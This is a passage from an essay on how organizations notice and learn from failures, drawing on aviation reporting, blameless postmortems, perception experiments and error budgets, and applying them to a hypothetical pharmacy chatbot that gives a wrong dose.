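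*Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of these ideas by Finland's transport agency, Traficom, describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day" and notes that this state of mind is not easy to sustain.

Learning from failures may be harder still when they are frequent. Edmondson and Anita Tucker studied this problem in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals, which she had chosen partly for their excellent nursing. The nurses ran into almost one failure an hour, usually missing supplies, information or medicines. In 93% of cases they found a quick fix, such as taking supplies from the unit next door, and went back to caring for the patient. In the other 7% they told somebody who might be able to deal with the cause, and Tucker was lenient about what counted as doing so.

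These nurses were experienced and dedicated, and they coped so well that their hospitals learned almost nothing from the failures. This was only partly because the nurses expected things to fail. They also had little spare time, and people in their profession admired those who solved problems without bothering anyone. But the study shows that skilled people can be frustrated by the same faults every day and still not escalate them.

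A known error rate can help an organization notice failures if someone compares each person's results with it. Experts reading mammograms (breast X-rays) have an expected error rate of 10–15%, so a single missed tumour reveals little about a doctor. When Kim Adcock became head of radiology at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, he used years of patient records to show each doctor whether their error rate fell within the expected range, and to decide where to look more closely. He also let doctors go back to the images they had misread and work out why they had missed each tumour.

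The main weakness of the research on high reliability is that researchers chose these organizations for their good records. Accident inquiries have the opposite problem because they start from disasters. A study of safe ships cannot show whether watchful, worried crews are just as common on ships that have accidents. Aircraft carriers also differ from most workplaces in their training and discipline, either of which could explain their records. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) adds that scholars in the field have oversimplified the processes that can undermine their own recommendations. Weick and colleagues also cite Edmondson's hospital study to support their argument, so the two pieces of work are not fully independent.

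### Error management in ordinary companies

Companies with no special reputation for safety offer a fairer test. In *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance*, van Dyck, Frese and colleagues (2005) surveyed managers at 65 Dutch and 47 German companies, mostly medium-sized. The researchers assumed that nobody can prevent every human error, so a company must also decide how to respond when one happens. They say a company has an error management culture when its people talk about errors, help one another with them, and try to detect and analyse them quickly. Managers rated how well 17 statements about such habits described their own company.

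| Country | Measure of performance | Companies | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Managers' rating of the company's success | 65 | 0.42 |
| Netherlands | A consultancy's index of financial survivability | 25 | 0.51 |
| Germany | Managers' rating of the company's success | 47 | 0.58 |
| Germany | Return on assets, allowing for the previous year's | 47 | 0.27 |

An effect of 0.27 means that a company scoring one standard deviation higher on error management culture typically had a return on assets 0.27 standard deviations higher. For a German manufacturer, that would be the difference between a return of 7.7% and 10%.

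The largest effect, 0.58, is one of the least convincing, because the same managers rated both the culture and the company's success. The figure of 0.27 is better evidence, since it is based on company accounts and allows for earlier profits. But the profits used were for all of 1998 and the survey went out that autumn, so a good year may have made managers think better of how their company handled mistakes. Researchers also could not assign a culture to some companies but not others, as they can with error management training in experiments.

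Only about a fifth of the invited companies took part, and managers may not know what their staff conceal. In one Dutch retail company, a manager complained that workers left their identification codes off their work so nobody could tell who had made a mistake.

Van Dyck and colleagues used a separate scale to measure how much people covered up errors and felt strain over them, and found no significant relationship between those scores and performance. This result fits poorly with the general case for candour, but they suspect that the scale mixed two things, since people may also feel strain because they care about doing good work.

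The study was about business performance, and the errors the managers described had nothing to do with safety. One company had printed three million letters with addresses that did not fit the envelope windows, and another had hired 17 temporary workers twice over. Companies that expect such errors and handle them openly may well be more profitable, but higher profits would not show whether they also notice dangerous faults sooner.

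### Confidential reporting in aviation

Since 1976, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected confidential reports about incidents and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the system's origins to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974 and an incident that foreshadowed it. A United Airlines crew had that incident in October, but people outside the company did not hear about it.

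The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, provides most of the reporting system's funding, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024). But the FAA can also fine people and suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such powers, receives the reports. *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* calls NASA the "honest broker" of the data.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with their name on it as proof that they reported, and destroys the original. By the time it had collected 1.4 million reports, NASA had never revealed a reporter's identity.

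The FAA does not use the reports as evidence against people, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record a finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
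- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to people who can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on a disused piece of pavement and move it nearer the runway, so that crews would not think the pavement was in use.

The number of reports the system receives is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. It rose from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023 without a matching rise in danger, and it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. People choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to do so, which probably makes some kinds of event look more common than others. NASA does not check whether the reports are true (NASA,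 *ASRS Database Online*), and fewer than 20% of them enter the database (FAA, *Business Rules*). A search of the database can turn up a hazard that nobody had recognized, but it can't establish how common the hazard is. NASA (2017) described the ASRS as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses.

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected the early proposals, including a 2023 proposal for voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, with limited immunity and a short reporting form. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 96% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to one another.

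Copying the aviation system would not address some fears about reporting. The FAA's waiver protects pilots from the regulator, but an engineer at an AI company may be more afraid of their employer. The company may fear bad publicity, because everyone can learn from a shared incident but only the company that shares it gets the publicity.

### Blameless postmortems

Software companies often say openly that their systems will fail. In a 2012 post, which he reprinted on his blog Kitchen Soap in 2013, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy called failure a "foregone conclusion". *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), calls outages "inevitable given our scale and velocity of change". Both companies still expect staff to explain each significant failure in a blameless postmortem. AI companies have since used this format for some of their own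 products.

Google's later workbook includes a chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, about an outage that began during a routine, automated job to retire old servers. The program wiped the disks in one rack, as intended, but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty, and because of a bug the program treated an empty list as "every machine". Within minutes it had wiped all the servers of that type worldwide. Google had enough spare capacity that few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

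Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem. At Google, common triggers include any data loss, a user-visible outage above a set threshold, a slow recovery, and a fault that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem. Under the looser rule in Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*, staff review significant incidents whose outcome surprised them. Surprise could be a poor trigger for AI products, because people who expect wrong answers will not be surprised by one. Fixed triggers avoid this problem for the faults they cover.

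The people involved in a failure describe what they did and when, what they saw happen, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw wants to know why each action made sense to the person at the time. He argues that an engineer who expects punishment will leave out these details, so managers will know less about how people really work and hidden faults can remain until they cause another failure.

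The team uses these accounts to write down the effect on users, the steps that ended the incident, its causes and the changes that should prevent another. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the search for causes went deep enough. The finished document goes by default to everyone in the company, because other teams may have the same weakness. New engineers at Google sometimes act out an old incident, each playing one of the original roles.

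Each proposed change needs a named owner, a priority, a tracking number and a clear test of when it is finished. In *Postmortem Action Items*, Google's Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) explain that an outage visible to users must lead to at least one change in the top two of four priority levels. They prefer a specific task, such as adding an alert that fires when more than 1% of a service's responses are errors, to a vague promise to "investigate monitoring".

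After the servers were wiped, engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the automation. Three years later, a similar incident took some servers of the same type out of service, but it spread more slowly and affected far fewer servers, which Google credits to the earlier changes. Google is also confident that postmortems have reduced its outages overall, but it publishes no figures to support this. A count of all incidents would not be enough, since open teams may record more of them. A better measure would be how often causes recur after a team has reviewed them, compared with causes nobody reviewed.

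### Objections to blameless reviews

Some software engineers think blamelessness has gone too far. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* points out that software reviews are far more frequent than reviews in aviation or medicine and usually concern much less serious failures. Software reviews are therefore part of how a company holds people to account day to day, and if nobody ever says whose fault a failure was, individuals and teams miss a chance to learn.

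Allspaw replies that engineers who make a mistake are still "on the hook", because they know the most about it and should help prevent the next one. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. It is a good answer when the engineer does the work, and a company can easily check whether the promised change happened.

The changes that postmortems call for often don't get made. Google staff have written thousands of postmortems, and Lunney and colleagues report that the most common shortcoming is a lack of follow-up. Among finished changes, high-priority ones had taken less time on average than low-priority ones, but among unfinished changes, those with the second-highest priority had been open almost as long as those with the lowest. Lunney and colleagues argue that a team that never makes the change has implicitly agreed to suffer the same outage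 again. NASA did something similar when it reviewed the O-rings after successive flights and kept accepting the risk. To improve follow-up, Google rewards people for completing changes as well as for writing postmortems, and has senior managers review unfinished changes.

Blameless language can also hide a decision. The workbook gives a hypothetical example in which a vice-president says after an outage that "someone must have known beforehand this was a bad idea" and asks why nobody listened. An engineer suggests asking "generically" whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. This wording is kinder and may get a more honest answer from people who would otherwise defend themselves, but it could also leave out the most important fact. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, particular engineers objected for a specific reason, and particular managers overruled them.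 A review that recorded only "missed warning signs" would omit the objection and the decision to overrule it.

A review can keep such facts without punishing anyone if it records who had the authority to decide, what they knew and what they chose. Allspaw's method depends on these details, although he mostly discusses engineers. Managers have more power over what goes into the final document, so their decisions need at least as much scrutiny. The NTSB's inquiry into the Uber crash examined the company's decisions as well as the operator's distraction.

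Some teams go further and avoid discussing what anyone did, so their effort to avoid blame silences people as punishment would. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes reviews that stop at "human error", and others where somebody cuts off the discussion with "we can't talk about what Chuck did".

### Just culture

In a just culture, an organization decides which acts deserve punishment so that people can report everything else without fear. In a widely used version by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, managers console someone who makes an honest error, coach someone who takes a risk without recognizing it or while believing it is justified, and punish someone who consciously disregards a serious risk. The FAA uses a simpler rule and offers its waiver only for inadvertent violations.

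Whether a person is at fault for an act can depend on the circumstances. The Friday Deploy describes an engineer who bypasses three warnings before doing something destructive, which looks like poor judgement. But if every example in the company's own documentation includes the setting that turns those warnings off, most of the fault lies with the documentation. Someone who keeps causing incidents may be the problem, but when many people make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share.

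Lunney and colleagues suggest asking whether the next person would have made the same mistake, and whether a new employee or a sleepy engineer at four in the morning could have. Safety researchers call a similar question the substitution test. If a competent colleague would probably have acted the same way, punishing the individual is unfair and will not prevent the mistake from happening again.

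The test works poorly when a whole group has come to accept a danger. Many of NASA's managers would have passed it. Their colleagues judged foam strikes the same way, and Vaughan found that those who approved *Challenger*'s earlier flights had mostly followed the rules. Clearing each of them would be fair, but it would leave the group's standard unchanged. Suppose everyone on the pharmacy chain's support desk files wrong answers under "hallucination", and one worker files the overdose there too. That worker has neither slipped nor been reckless. Punishment would discourage the others from speaking up, and sympathy wouldn't change the category, so whoever owns the list of categories has to change it.

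## What experiments found about expectation and noticing

Edmondson could not tell the errors her hospital units had avoided from those they had kept quiet about. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They can also randomly choose who reads a warning, so if those people notice more errors, the warning is probably the reason. But experiments usually leave out what makes reporting a fault at work difficult, such as a boss and a deadline.

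### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. In different versions, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time. A pharmacy chain with this bias would question its head of product if a child was poisoned, but not if a father prevented the poisoning by happening to read the box, even though her decision was the same in both cases.

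Near misses also affected the risks people took themselves. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures and gave some people an extra paragraph about near misses. Those people chose the riskier option more often. Since both groups had the same statistics, Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had changed how dangerous the situation felt. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) similarly found, in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, that people who knew of earlier lucky escapes from storms were less likely to buy flood insurance.

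Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Participants in these experiments already had information about the odds from the researchers, so one more near miss added little to what they knew. An AI company rarely knows the chance that a given kind of error will hurt someone. Ten thousand harmless cases would be good evidence that the chance is low, but three would not be, as NASA's reasoning about foam showed.

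Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to take more risk when the hazard returned, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged them to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to handle a danger in deep-water oil drilling.

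A support worker at the pharmacy chain could truthfully write either of these reports:

- "The chatbot gave a wrong volume. The customer noticed and nobody was harmed."
- "A child would have received several times the correct dose if her father had not checked the box."

Judging by the experiments, the second report would get more action. But it also states the harm that nearly occurred. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, attributes the effect to that information, and believes that near misses mainly change how people picture the consequences, while their estimate of the likelihood stays about the same. If so, replacing the word "error" with "near miss" on a form would achieve little unless the form also had a field for what could have happened. A more accurate failure rate might not help either, since people who feel safe may already accept the rate.

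### When faults become rare

Makers of AI products hope each new version will fail less often. Two well-known sets of experiments gave conflicting results about how rarer failures affect the people who check for them.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%. Players of a baggage-screening game did worse still with the rarest items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. (Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see.)

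People sometimes see a rare target but fail to report it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer, and when tools were rare, this group missed far fewer of them.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed when people could not correct an answer | Tools missed when they could |
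|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too fast. Letting people correct their answers doesn't always solve the problem, though. In Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe's *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), people searching more complicated images of baggage still missed many rare targets.

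Boredom may be a larger cause of misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. On a quarter of the searches, the program then asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare. The researchers relied on people's own reports and could not assign anyone to daydream, so the causal claim is less secure than the title suggests. But the explanation fits the work of a reviewer who reads hundreds of correct chatbot answers in a row.

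Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue. Students who saw a steady mix kept the same standard.

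The shift still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also appeared in less trivial judgements. As threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the neutral faces threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

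Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50%, students stopped calling some of the borderline dots blue. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to normalization of deviance, because people stopped counting mild cases after seeing many more extreme ones, without deciding to lower the standard. A support desk that handled many absurd chatbot answers after a launch might likewise stop recording the slightly wrong ones. However, the students had nothing at stake and no written standard to consult, while a support desk could have a written standard.

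When errors become rare, reviewers could overlook them or start finding errors everywhere. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that which of these happens depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. The analysis covered 51 people who judged blue and purple dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't.

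Some arithmetic shows why feedback has this effect. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones:

| | 500 bad answers in 1,000 | 20 bad answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers missed | 50 | 2 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 25 | 49 |

The reviewer is equally skilled whether bad answers are common or rare, but when they are rare, almost all of the reviewer's mistakes are false alarms. A reviewer who is told about each mistake will learn to flag less. Without feedback, the reviewer knows only that most of their verdicts are now "fine", and may suspect they are being careless and start flagging more.

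Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same when people searched a display instead of judging a single dot. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who received none didn't miss more, but they raised more false alarms. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups grew more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

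That last result is one of several suggesting that people widen their standards less reliably than they miss rare targets. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe also review three studies in which people judged, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. When matches or mismatches became rare, one study found that people widened their standard, another found a small effect, and the third found no significant change. In the 2021 experiments, people who first judged shapes with feedback kept their stricter habits and did not widen their standard after the feedback stopped. The effect seems strongest when nobody can say for certain what belongs in a category, such as the colour blue.

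Telling people a failure rate can have some of the same effect as giving them feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people how common abnormal cells would be. When the stated rate was low, people became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, even though nobody told them whether their answers were right. In another study they review, Littlefair and colleagues gave three groups of radiologists the same chest X-rays but led them to expect different amounts of disease. The expectation didn't significantly change how much disease the radiologists found, but it did make them less accurate at clearing healthy patients. This study comes close to testing what expecting failure does, and its result supports neither of the rival predictions very well.

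Staff at an AI company probably learn about their false alarms more often than their misses. When a support worker escalates a harmless answer, an engineer closes the report and the worker finds out, but if the worker passes a dangerous answer, the mistake may go unnoticed. If a dashboard also shows that 99.6% of answers are correct, the experiments suggest that workers will flag less as the product improves, at least for errors with a clear definition, such as a wrong dose. For vaguer faults, such as a "harmful tone", they may flag milder and milder cases. The number of reports could then hold steady while the product improved, and managers could conclude that nothing had changed.

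Planting errors can help people notice real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and told the students afterwards where it was, they found more of the real targets. Further experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback was not the main reason. But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved more at finding whichever letter was planted more often.

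Many countries require airport screening software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An AI company could similarly add known errors to the answers its reviewers read, both to help them catch real errors and to measure what share of the planted ones they catch. However, planting wrong closing times would probably do little to help reviewers catch drug doses that are too high.

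### Too many alarms

A company that asks staff to react to everything can get the opposite problem. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and found that 87% of the alarms from patients' monitors in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, called for no action. The more of these needless alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The researchers didn't control the alarms, so busy shifts could explain part of the delay.

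In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms, and varied the share of alarms that were real. About nine in ten people responded roughly in proportion to that share. This works badly when people can't tell real alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are real, a person who responds to a quarter of all alarms will ignore three-quarters of the real ones.

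A single false alarm does not always have this effect. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon describes a study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Evacuation orders are rare, and the people who receive them have hours to consider them and a lot to lose. Frequent automated alerts about possible hallucinations are much more like those from the hospital monitors.

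### Errors as a normal part of learning

The best experimental evidence for telling people to expect errors comes from training. In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, and instructors tell them that errors are a natural and useful part of learning. In *Effectiveness of error management training*, Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that compared this method with other training. The other training was mostly step-by-step instruction designed to prevent errors, or exploration without being told that errors are useful.

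People encouraged to make errors did better by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, which puts a typical member of that group ahead of about 67% of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.80 on new tasks that differed in structure from the training, but only 0.20 on tasks similar to it. The benefit did not appear during the training itself. Keith and Frese also found that the encouragement helped beyond the effect of free exploration.

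The large effect on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging for AI companies, whose products often fail in ways nobody has seen before. But these learners dealt with their own errors, saw the results at once and could try again, and the errors did no harm. Their training also included instructions to learn from errors, which a notice that "AI can make mistakes" lacks.

Left to themselves, people may also learn little from their errors. In *Not Learning From Failure—the Greatest Failure of All*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) report five experiments with 1,674 people. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, so feedback revealed the correct answer whether they were right or wrong. On a later test, however, they had learned less from the questions they got wrong, even when the researchers paid for correct answers. The researchers argue that people stop paying attention because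 failure hurts their self-esteem. In support of this, participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

Keith and Frese, with two colleagues, repeated this work in 2022 and found the effect again, but it was weaker when the feedback gave the correct answer. This partly reconciles the two sets of results. People learn more from failure when they are shown what was wrong, as a good trainer or a good postmortem does. The finding about other people's failures also gives Google a reason, besides shared weaknesses, to send its postmortems to the whole company, since the readers' own pride isn't at stake.

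Organizations may overestimate how much of this learning happens on its own. In *The Exaggerated Benefits of Failure* (2024), Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues report 11 studies in which people estimated how others fare after a setback. People were too optimistic about professionals retaking an exam they had failed, and about patients improving their health after a crisis such as a heart attack. This was partly because they assumed that people pay attention to their failures. A manager who believes that the team learns from every error may see no need to check whether the team has fixed them.

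### Warnings that an AI may be wrong

Several experiments have tested whether warnings help users catch a language model's mistakes, with mixed results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated. Some saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning made people better at detecting hallucinations and did not significantly reduce their trust in genuine answers.

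In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three changes to a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts, and giving no direct answer. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. The changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the model. In some cases, people became more confident after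 making the wrong choice.

The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who reads a false statement about a familiar subject can often spot it after a reminder to look. But a reminder doesn't help anyone solve a hard logic problem, so a person who can't check the answer can only trust the model less in general, including when it is right. The father with the painkiller could check the answer because the box in his hand gave the correct dose. If he had thrown the box away, the same warning could have made him anxious without telling him how much to give.

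A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it is the same whether the answer gives a correct dose or an overdose. These experiments each tested people over a short period, and a warning that works on the first day may not work after six months. They also tested users, not the staff who handle complaints.

### What transfers to the workplace

Most of these experiments concern seeing an anomaly and classifying it, the first two steps toward correcting it. The results on rare targets are the most likely to carry over to organizations, because researchers have found the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners at work as well as in students. The near-miss experiments included NASA staff, but they were reading about invented missions. Participants in the dot experiments did not have to report their judgments to a manager.

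Escalation brings in other people, and two studies of real organizations suggest how much that matters. An analysis of NASA's records from 1989 to 2010, reported in Design World and conducted by a team that included the near-miss researchers, found that NASA's people recognized more near misses, and made better use of them, when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. *Columbia* flew in a period when they recorded few near misses. Leaders' priorities were not assigned at random, so something else about those periods may have contributed, but the effect would have been almost impossible to test in a laboratory.

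The other study complicates the advice about wording. Gaskell's *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes research in which hospital staff ranked imagined near misses by how likely they would be to report them. Feeling safe to speak up made almost no difference when the event was far from harming a patient, but it mattered much more as the event came closer to causing harm. So a nervous employee is most likely to withhold or tone down the kind of report most likely to move a manager, such as one that a child nearly received an overdose.

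Experiments on individuals can't show how a group will interpret a failure. One engineer may remember last month's wrong dose as proof that customers check the box, while another remembers it as a near poisoning. Dillon points out that researchers do not yet know which view prevails when people with such different experiences have to decide together. In a company, the answer probably depends on who is more senior and how close the launch is. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, the people who were more worried were more junior.

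## What a tolerated failure rate hides, by calculation

The pharmacy chain's head of product could study her dashboard every morning and still miss the overdose, because the total number of errors can stay steady while the errors become more dangerous. Her target of 0.5% wrong answers is a tolerated failure rate, the share of wrong answers that an organization has decided to accept without special action. Arithmetic shows how large a fault such a rate can hide and why a sensible reviewer might close a report of it.

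### Error budgets

Google's engineers manage tolerated failure with an error budget, a fixed allowance of failure over a period. A team first sets a target, or service level objective, such as handling 99.9% of requests successfully. The other 0.1% is the budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a service with that target can be down for 43.2 minutes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the same figure for a month. Large services rarely go down everywhere at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead. The same target allows 1,000 failures in a million requests.

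Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the error budget remains. They slow down when it runs low, and when it is used up they stop releasing and work on reliability. Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy*, written for an imaginary game service, halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. A freeze makes sense because, by Thurgood's figures, software changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

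The budget also settles a dispute between developers and reliability engineers. Google judges developers largely on how fast they release and reliability engineers on how seldom the service fails, so they used to bargain over each risk, and the better negotiators could win. With a shared budget, developers who have nearly used it up ask for more testing themselves, since another failure would delay their own launch. The budget also discourages engineers from pursuing reliability that nobody would notice, since someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one.

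An error budget is a more disciplined way to expect failure than saying that failures are inevitable, because it sets a limit and a consequence for exceeding it. Google points out that this works only if somebody has the authority to stop a launch. The limit also has to hold, and Google lets a team that is struggling to launch features loosen its target. A lower target can be reasonable. In 2006, Google gave YouTube a lower target than its business products so that the site could change quickly. But if a team loosens its target every time it misses, the budget no longer limits failures.

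### When the failures are wrong answers

An outage is fairly easy to count, because the server returns an error code or nothing. A wrong answer from a language model normally arrives with the code for success, according to LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn’t built for AI* (2026). In a presentation about a language-model service, Bloomberg (2025) showed a 99.9% target that counted every response as a success unless it carried a server error code. That target would count a chatbot response recommending an overdose as a success. It is useful for checking that the service is running, but a company needs a different measure to learn whether the answers are right. According to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content.

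Wrong answers also vary much more in harm than minutes of an outage do. Google recognizes this problem in ordinary software. If a contacts app fails to show some profile pictures, engineers should fix it quickly, but if it shows one user's private contacts to somebody else, they should consider taking the whole service down, even if the number of failed requests is the same.

Google has since moved further from a single allowance. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, now need "error budgets of zero." Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never recommend an overdose, so for the pharmacy chain a budget of zero would have to mean investigating every case.

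Error budgets also don't count dangers that have not yet caused a failure. Google has a program that reduces a service's allowance of computing power when the service isn't using it all. In 2021 the program received wrong data about a critical service and scheduled a cut far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object, but nobody had arranged for it to notify anyone. The cut then caused a significant outage, but it had used none of the error budget during the weeks it was pending.

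### A severe fault inside the total

Suppose an AI product gives 1,000,000 answers a day and its maker tolerates an error rate of 2%. On an average day it makes 20,000 errors. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

so on about two days in three the total falls within 140 of the average. Now a new release introduces a fault that causes 100 severe errors a day. They add only about 0.7 standard deviations to the total, and chance alone produces a rise that large on roughly one day in four. One day's total can't reveal the fault.

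Waiting gradually makes the increase easier to detect, because the extra errors accumulate in proportion to the number of days, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The accumulated excess would take 18 days to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm, and by then the product would have made 1,800 extra severe errors.

The release may also have improved the product in other ways. If it cut the ordinary error rate from 2% to 1.9%, the daily figures would look like this:

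| Errors per day | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19,995 | 18,995 |
| Severe | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 20,000 | 19,100 |

The total has fallen by 900, more than six standard deviations, so the dashboard shows a clear improvement. The improvement is real for everyone except the people who received the severe errors. Waiting longer would not expose the fault, because the total would stay below its old level.

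Standard alerting rules would not catch it either. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging the engineer on duty, day or night, when errors over an hour run at 14.4 times the budgeted rate. With a 2% budget, that would require 28.8% of answers to be wrong. Thurgood's sample policy requires a postmortem when a single incident uses more than 20% of four weeks' budget, which here would be 112,000 errors. The fault would cause 2,800 in that time. Google designed these rules to protect the target, which the fault barely threatens.

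Counting severe errors separately makes the same fault obvious. If they normally occur five times a day, their standard deviation is about 2.2, so a day with 105 is about 45 standard deviations above normal. The company could set an alarm at 15 a day and expect a false alarm about once in 12 years. If a fault added only 20 severe errors a day, that alarm would have a 99% chance of catching it on the first day.

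Sorting questions by topic is easier than judging severity and achieves some of the same effect. If 10,000 of the million questions concern doses, and 2% of the answers to them are usually wrong, the company should expect 200 such errors a day, with a standard deviation of 14. A hundred more errors would be seven standard deviations above the expected number. For ordinary services, Google similarly recommends a target of 99.99% for critical requests such as logging in and 99% for background tasks that users hardly notice. LeadDev advises reporting the quality of AI answers separately for each group of customers, because the overall figure may hide a fault that affects 3% of requests, all from one group.

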